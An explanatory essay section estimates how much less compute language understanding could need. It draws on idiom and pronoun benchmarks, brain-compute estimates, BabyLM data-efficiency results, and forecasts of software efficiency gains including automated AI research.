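Small models might recover rare knowledge by looking it up. In a simple test of this, Phelps and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write definitions of the idioms, then added them to the questions for smaller reasoning models. On FLUTE, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.58 to 0.66 and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Scores on DICE did not change significantly, because a definition does not show which sense the writer intends.

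Even the improvement on FLUTE only partly reversed an earlier loss in performance. The 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model comes from a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had trained heavily on mathematics. The ordinary Qwen2.5 of the same size, which lacks that training, scored 0.85 on FLUTE without any definitions.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model uses only about 7.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to read a 25-token definition. The 32-billion-parameter model would use 50 times as much to read a 60-token question. If a page has ten unusual phrases, their definitions add a quarter to the reading compute. Looking up a 500-token article for each phrase would instead make the total six times as large. The program also has to identify which phrases to look up. It can easily find "kick the bucket" in a list, but "a modest proposal" could be an ordinary description rather than an allusion.

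Larger lookup systems can save more on general text. In 2022 DeepMind reported that RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters and a database of 2 trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer parameters. Some of that gain came from passages in the database that overlapped with the test text. Predicting text well on average also does not show that a model understands rare idioms.

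Longer reasoning helps some models with context. On DICE, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.80 to 0.86 when it had been trained to reason, almost matching the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning. But the smaller model uses less compute than the larger one only if its reasoning is short, fewer than about 77 tokens for a 60-token question. Even then it saves little if any time, because models write tokens one by one, which is much slower than reading them.

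The gain was even smaller for pronouns. When Shore and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its average response grew from about 14 words to 135, and its accuracy on clear sentences rose from 88% to 90%. Llama's accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. Mo and colleagues found that reasoning made most of the models they tested more balanced in judging ambiguity, but the task remained hard. In one case, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 described both readings of a phrase, then dismissed one as less natural and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous.

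### What counts as good enough

How much compute better software can save depends heavily on the standard of understanding required. The next table compares some of these models with the 8-billion-parameter example by the compute they need to read a page. That compute is proportional to a model's size.

| Standard | Model that roughly meets it | Compute compared with the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent stories in a small child's vocabulary | Under 10 million parameters | At least 800 times less |
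| English grammar, 85% on BLiMP | 98 million | About 80 times less |
| Matching common English idioms to their meanings, 0.85 on FLUTE | 1.5 billion | About 5 times less |
| Pronouns, 68% on WinoGrande | 2.6 billion | About 3 times less |
| Telling idiomatic from literal English in context, 0.80 to 0.87 on DICE | 14 to 32 billion | About 2 to 4 times more |
| Idioms in languages with little text, over 90% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown |

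These figures are rough. ELC-BERT has to reread a sentence once per word to judge its grammar, which uses up much of its 80-fold saving on that test. The idiom scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer small models may do better. Still, a thousandfold cut looks close for simple fluent English, while these tests don't show even a tenfold cut for idioms in context.

Most sentences don't need the higher standards, so a program could use a tiny model for easy text and pass hard sentences to a large one. But if it sends 5% of the text to the 8-billion-parameter model, it can't cut computing more than 20-fold, however small the other model is. For a thousandfold cut, it would have to send less than 0.1%. The tiny model would also have to recognise which sentences it was likely to misread, and on the Chinese test most models with up to 32 billion parameters were no more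 accurate at identifying ambiguous sentences than a program that always answered "no".

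## Limits and forecasts: how much further the compute could fall

Tests of existing models show what developers have achieved so far, but a better program might need much less computing. People have tried to gauge how much less by looking at the brain, at how little language a child hears, and at how few bits a speaker seems to need to store a language.

### Operations per word in the brain

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on how much computing it would take to match the human brain. His main estimate multiplies three quantities. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, and reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought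 it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software.

The range is wide because nobody knows which events in the brain matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, where the low end counts only the signals that cross synapses. Adding the processing inside each nerve cell's branches, and then slower chemical processes, raises the figure by orders of magnitude.

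People take in about three words a second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it uses about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per word. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples uses about 2 × 10¹⁰, some 16,000 times less. Even at Carlsmith's lowest figure, the brain performs about 160 times as many operations per word as the model.

The comparison overstates the computing the brain uses for language, because the brain also sees, moves the body and remembers what happened yesterday. If only 1% of its activity served language, Carlsmith's lowest figure would give about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per word, close to what the model uses. Even that would not be a lower bound, because Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, and a better program might need less. A pocket calculator, for example, adds two numbers with far fewer operations than a brain performs in the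 same time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to all such comparisons in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that brains and programs use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The amount a program needs also changes as its designers come to understand the problem better. One of his examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected machines to match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to write a program that would match the brain.

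If Yudkowsky is right, we can't use the brain to judge whether the compute needed for reading must stay near its present level or could fall a thousandfold. The brain is more useful as a yardstick for training, because it does learn language with whatever computing it has, and training the largest models takes far more compute than Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole childhood.

### What a child hears

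A child hears perhaps 10 million to 100 million words before the teenage years. The smallest Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times the higher figure. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues), which covers the 2025 BabyLM competition, describes the competition's aim as closing this gap in data efficiency between human and machine learners. The 2026 competition kept the two standard limits of 10 million and 100 million words and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

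The best entries mostly change what a model has to predict, so that it learns more from each sentence. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on language tasks among models trained on 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, as BERT does, but changed which words were hidden as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word.

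Models trained on this little text partly learn how a question word relates to a gap later in the sentence, as in "What did the boy eat?", but still often fail to apply the pattern to other constructions. The 2026 tests go well beyond grammar. Those listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) include Winograd schemas, basic knowledge of the world, keeping track of things in a story, and comparisons to human reading times.

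People disagree about what the gap in text implies for compute. Optimists argue that training compute falls in proportion to the amount of text. If a model with 8 billion parameters could learn as much from 100 million words as it now does from 11 trillion, its training would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7 × 10²³, a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) treats humans as proof that an algorithm can learn from as little data as they do. It expresses less confidence that training a model from scratch will reach that efficiency, because it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved so far.

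The opposing argument is that a learner can make up for scarce text by doing more computing on each word. BabyLM's rules allow this. They now limit entrants to ten passes through the text, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* points out that they don't limit FLOP. The recursive transformers in its title do more computing on each word by running text through the same layers repeatedly. The organisers of the 2024 competition reported a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its average score.

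Carlsmith's central estimate suggests that children may rely on the same trade. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 13 years, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each of 100 million words heard. Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes only about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per word. The child therefore uses some 65,000 times as much compute per word, which cancels out most of the saving in text:

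| Learner | Words | Compute per word | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child to age 13, at 10¹³ FLOP per second | 100 million | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Child to age 13, at 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Child to age 13, at 10¹⁷ | 100 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 11 trillion | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10²³ |

Estimates of the child's compute range from less than a hundredth of the model's to more than fifty times as much. Most of the child's computing goes into things other than language, and the child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The gap in text is real, but on this evidence it doesn't show that compute can be cut by a large amount.

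For grammar alone, small models provide more direct evidence. ELC-BERT, the BabyLM winner that matched Llama 2 70B on BLiMP, would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for ten passes through 100 million words, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. ELC-BERT competed before BabyLM introduced its ten-pass limit and may have made many more passes, but even a thousand would take only about one ten-thousandth of Llama 2 70B's training compute.

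### A language in 1.5 megabytes

In 2019 the psychologists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult has stored about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, of information about English. Some 12 million of those bits are for the meanings of 40,000 words, or 300 bits per word. The sounds and frequencies of the words take up most of the rest, and grammar needs only about 700 bits.

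At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of about 2 bits per parameter, 12.5 million bits would fit in about 6 million parameters, roughly 1,300 times fewer than 8 billion. A model of that size would use only 1.2 × 10⁷ FLOP per token, so a thousandfold cut looks possible at first sight.

However, the estimate leaves out most of what a reader needs. Three hundred bits might be enough to distinguish a playpen from a writing pen and from the other 40,000 meanings, but they don't include the fact that a toy box fits only in the playpen. Adding 25,000 idioms at 100 bits each would raise the total by only a fifth. World knowledge would add far more. Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks is 14 billion bits, over a thousand times as much as the language itself. A reader of ordinary prose needs only part of that, but nobody has measured how much.

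The amount a program stores also differs from the amount it computes. The six grammar rules for the telescope sentence fit in a few bytes, but the CKY parser has to try 165 divisions to apply them to ten words. The vocabulary table in the smallest Llama 3 stores much more but takes little computing to use. It lists 4,096 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens, which makes over 500 million parameters, some 80 times as many as Mollica and Piantadosi's figure would need. To look up a token, the model copies one row.

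A speaker's 1.5 megabytes are also useless without a brain that can apply them, and Mollica and Piantadosi didn't try to estimate the size of that machinery. A 6-million-parameter model would have to hold both the words and the procedures for tracking who did what, resolving pronouns and weighing one reading against another. The TinyStories models show that some of this fits in under 10 million parameters, at least for a small child's vocabulary.

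### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

The largest published estimate of the room for improvement comes from a rough research note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It suggests that better software could eventually be worth about 12 orders of magnitude more compute. The calculation concerns training and goes as follows:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for some 30 years.
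2. A future model, which the note calls GPT-6, might take 10²⁹ FLOP to train if compute kept growing as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If its operations were as useful as the brain's, it would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.
3. People are far from the best possible learners. They spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Better data and better algorithms might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
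4. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The first 5 orders of magnitude depend on a training run that was hypothetical when Forethought wrote. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 500 times the estimate for a human lifetime. Carlsmith's range could raise or lower that ratio by a factor of 100. The further 4 to 10 orders are a judgement not based on measurement, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to the whole calculation. Forethought acknowledges that a model's operations might be more or less useful than a brain's.

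It would also be a mistake to apply the 12 orders of magnitude to a fixed ability. They would reduce the training of an 8-billion-parameter model to 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, about what that model now uses to read 45 tokens. The same reduction in inference would leave less than a fiftieth of an operation per token, which is impossible for any program that responds to what it reads. A fixed task has its own minimum compute, and the potential for improving the most capable models is little help in estimating it.

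### What past rates imply

Most forecasts extend past progress instead. Dario Amodei's January 2025 guess of about a fourfold gain a year would give a thousandfold cut in five years. He contrasted it with an estimate of 1.68-fold a year that his team at OpenAI had published in 2020. He said the older figure left out "efficiency and hardware", and it isn't clear whether his new one includes them. If it does, the yearly gain from software alone is less than fourfold.

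Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches the same rate, a doubling of efficiency every 6 months for both training and running models, through a reasonable compromise between two imperfect measures. Training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months, which Forethought considers too slow because it leaves out post-training. The cost of running models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months, which Forethought considers too fast because it includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

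The same work gives some reason for caution about long extrapolations. In a survey of all kinds of algorithms, covering several decades of progress on very large problems, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Language models have so far been in the fastest group, but some of the slower families may once have been there too.

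*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), assumes that better software cuts the computing needed to train a model 3- to 6-fold a year and the computing needed to run one about 3-fold. It combines the rate for running a model with hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year, and concludes that the cost of a fixed task should fall at least 4-fold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Software alone would cut the computing needed to run a model a thousandfold in a little over six years. If the trends last only five more years, which the report also considers possible, software would cut it about 240-fold.

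Tadepalli combines four estimates in an October 2026 paper, giving half the weight to the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices. The other three share the rest equally: the training estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a similar one for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale. The combined estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

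| Source | Yearly gain from software | Time to a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) | 7.5 years (3.4 to 16) |
| Genewein and colleagues, running a model | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Genewein and colleagues, training | 3 to 6 times | 3.9 to 6.3 years |
| Amodei | 4 times, possibly with hardware | 5 years |
| Forethought | 4 times | 5 years |
| Ho's best guess, for training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3 years (1.8 to 10) |

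The middle rows largely draw on the same few studies, so their agreement does little to confirm them. Tadepalli, Forethought, and Genewein and colleagues all use the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which Whitfill's criticism puts in doubt. Two of the three also rely on the price study, whose rate may be too high for ordinary prose.

### Why the gains could slow

The most serious problem for these extrapolations is that some software gains grow with the compute budget. Forethought suggests that software progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. An efficiency gain of 4 times a year would then fall to 2 times a year, and a thousandfold cut in compute would take ten years instead of five.

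Training compute for the best models is still growing about fivefold a year, so these gains should continue for them. A developer who wants to match today's performance with a thousandth of the compute will benefit less, because scale-dependent methods save less in smaller training runs. The gain that Tadepalli counts as independent of scale is only about 9% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold cut would take nearly 80 years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the experiments behind it kept the training text the same and tested only some of the field's innovations.

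Good text may also run out. Forethought distinguishes between too little text, text of too low a quality, and a lack of text covering a particular skill. It accepts that the first two already reduce the benefit of larger training runs. Filtering can only bring a collection closer to the best that people have written. To go further, AI systems would have to produce better material themselves, which takes a lot of compute. Forethought argues that they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It expects data shortages to slow a rapid acceleration of AI progress, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it took.

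The ceiling on text quality should matter less for ordinary language than for research or mathematics. A model can learn what "kick the bucket" means from ordinary human writing, because people's usage determines its meaning. Coverage is the harder problem, because some dialects, rare idioms and allusions appear in very little text. Models could write more examples, but only of expressions they already understand.

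Past gains also took a growing number of researchers. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Comparing this with the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, he finds that each doubling of the total research done has made models about 2.1 times more efficient. On that estimate, a further thousandfold gain would take about 640 times as much research as the field has done so far.

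Companies cannot keep more than doubling their staff every year. Tadepalli's formulas imply that if staff numbers stayed constant from now on, the gain over the next five years would be only about 6-fold, compared with almost 100-fold if the past trend continued. The gain would be nearer 12-fold if much of today's research duplicates other research, because a large staff then contributes less than in proportion to its size. The forecasts in the table assume that research effort keeps growing rapidly, and after a few years most of that growth would have to come from AI systems.

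### Why automated research could speed them up

AI systems that can do AI research would remove the limit set by the number of human researchers. Forethought argues that once AI can do all of this research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If these automated researchers found ways to run models with less compute, the same chips could run still more of them. Progress in software would then speed up further progress without any new hardware.

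Tadepalli works out what this feedback requires by modeling research as many tasks that depend on one another. AI can improve by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. If only its efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only takes on more tasks, the company has to spread a fixed stock of chips over them. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI improves fast enough in both ways.

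He measures "fast enough" by how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If the number is above 1, each round of progress contributes more than enough to produce the next. He estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For the range of tasks, the estimate is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). When he drew values at random from the ranges for all the inputs, progress accelerated in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too poor to support one.

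The outcome depends mainly on the rate of software progress, for which the evidence conflicts most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The outcome also depends on Tadepalli's choice of weights. The ratio would be about 1.4 with the price estimate alone and about 0.1 with only the gains that don't depend on scale.

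Tadepalli's model also leaves out some obstacles. Researchers need compute for experiments, and a large training run can take months no matter how many automated researchers there are. Forethought replies that better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs. That is true of methods that researchers can test on small models, but some of the most valuable methods may outperform others only at large scale. Forethought thinks this scale-dependence could halve the efficiency ratio, from 1.07 to about 0.54. At that ratio, automated researchers would still find improvements, but each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before.

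Even if progress accelerated rapidly, it might not be aimed at understanding language. Forethought expects that companies in such a period would train their systems mainly on data that makes them better at AI research and related work such as mathematics and programming. Ways to prove theorems with less compute might not help with ordinary language, but general improvements in training probably would, since a learning method that works in one field usually works in others.
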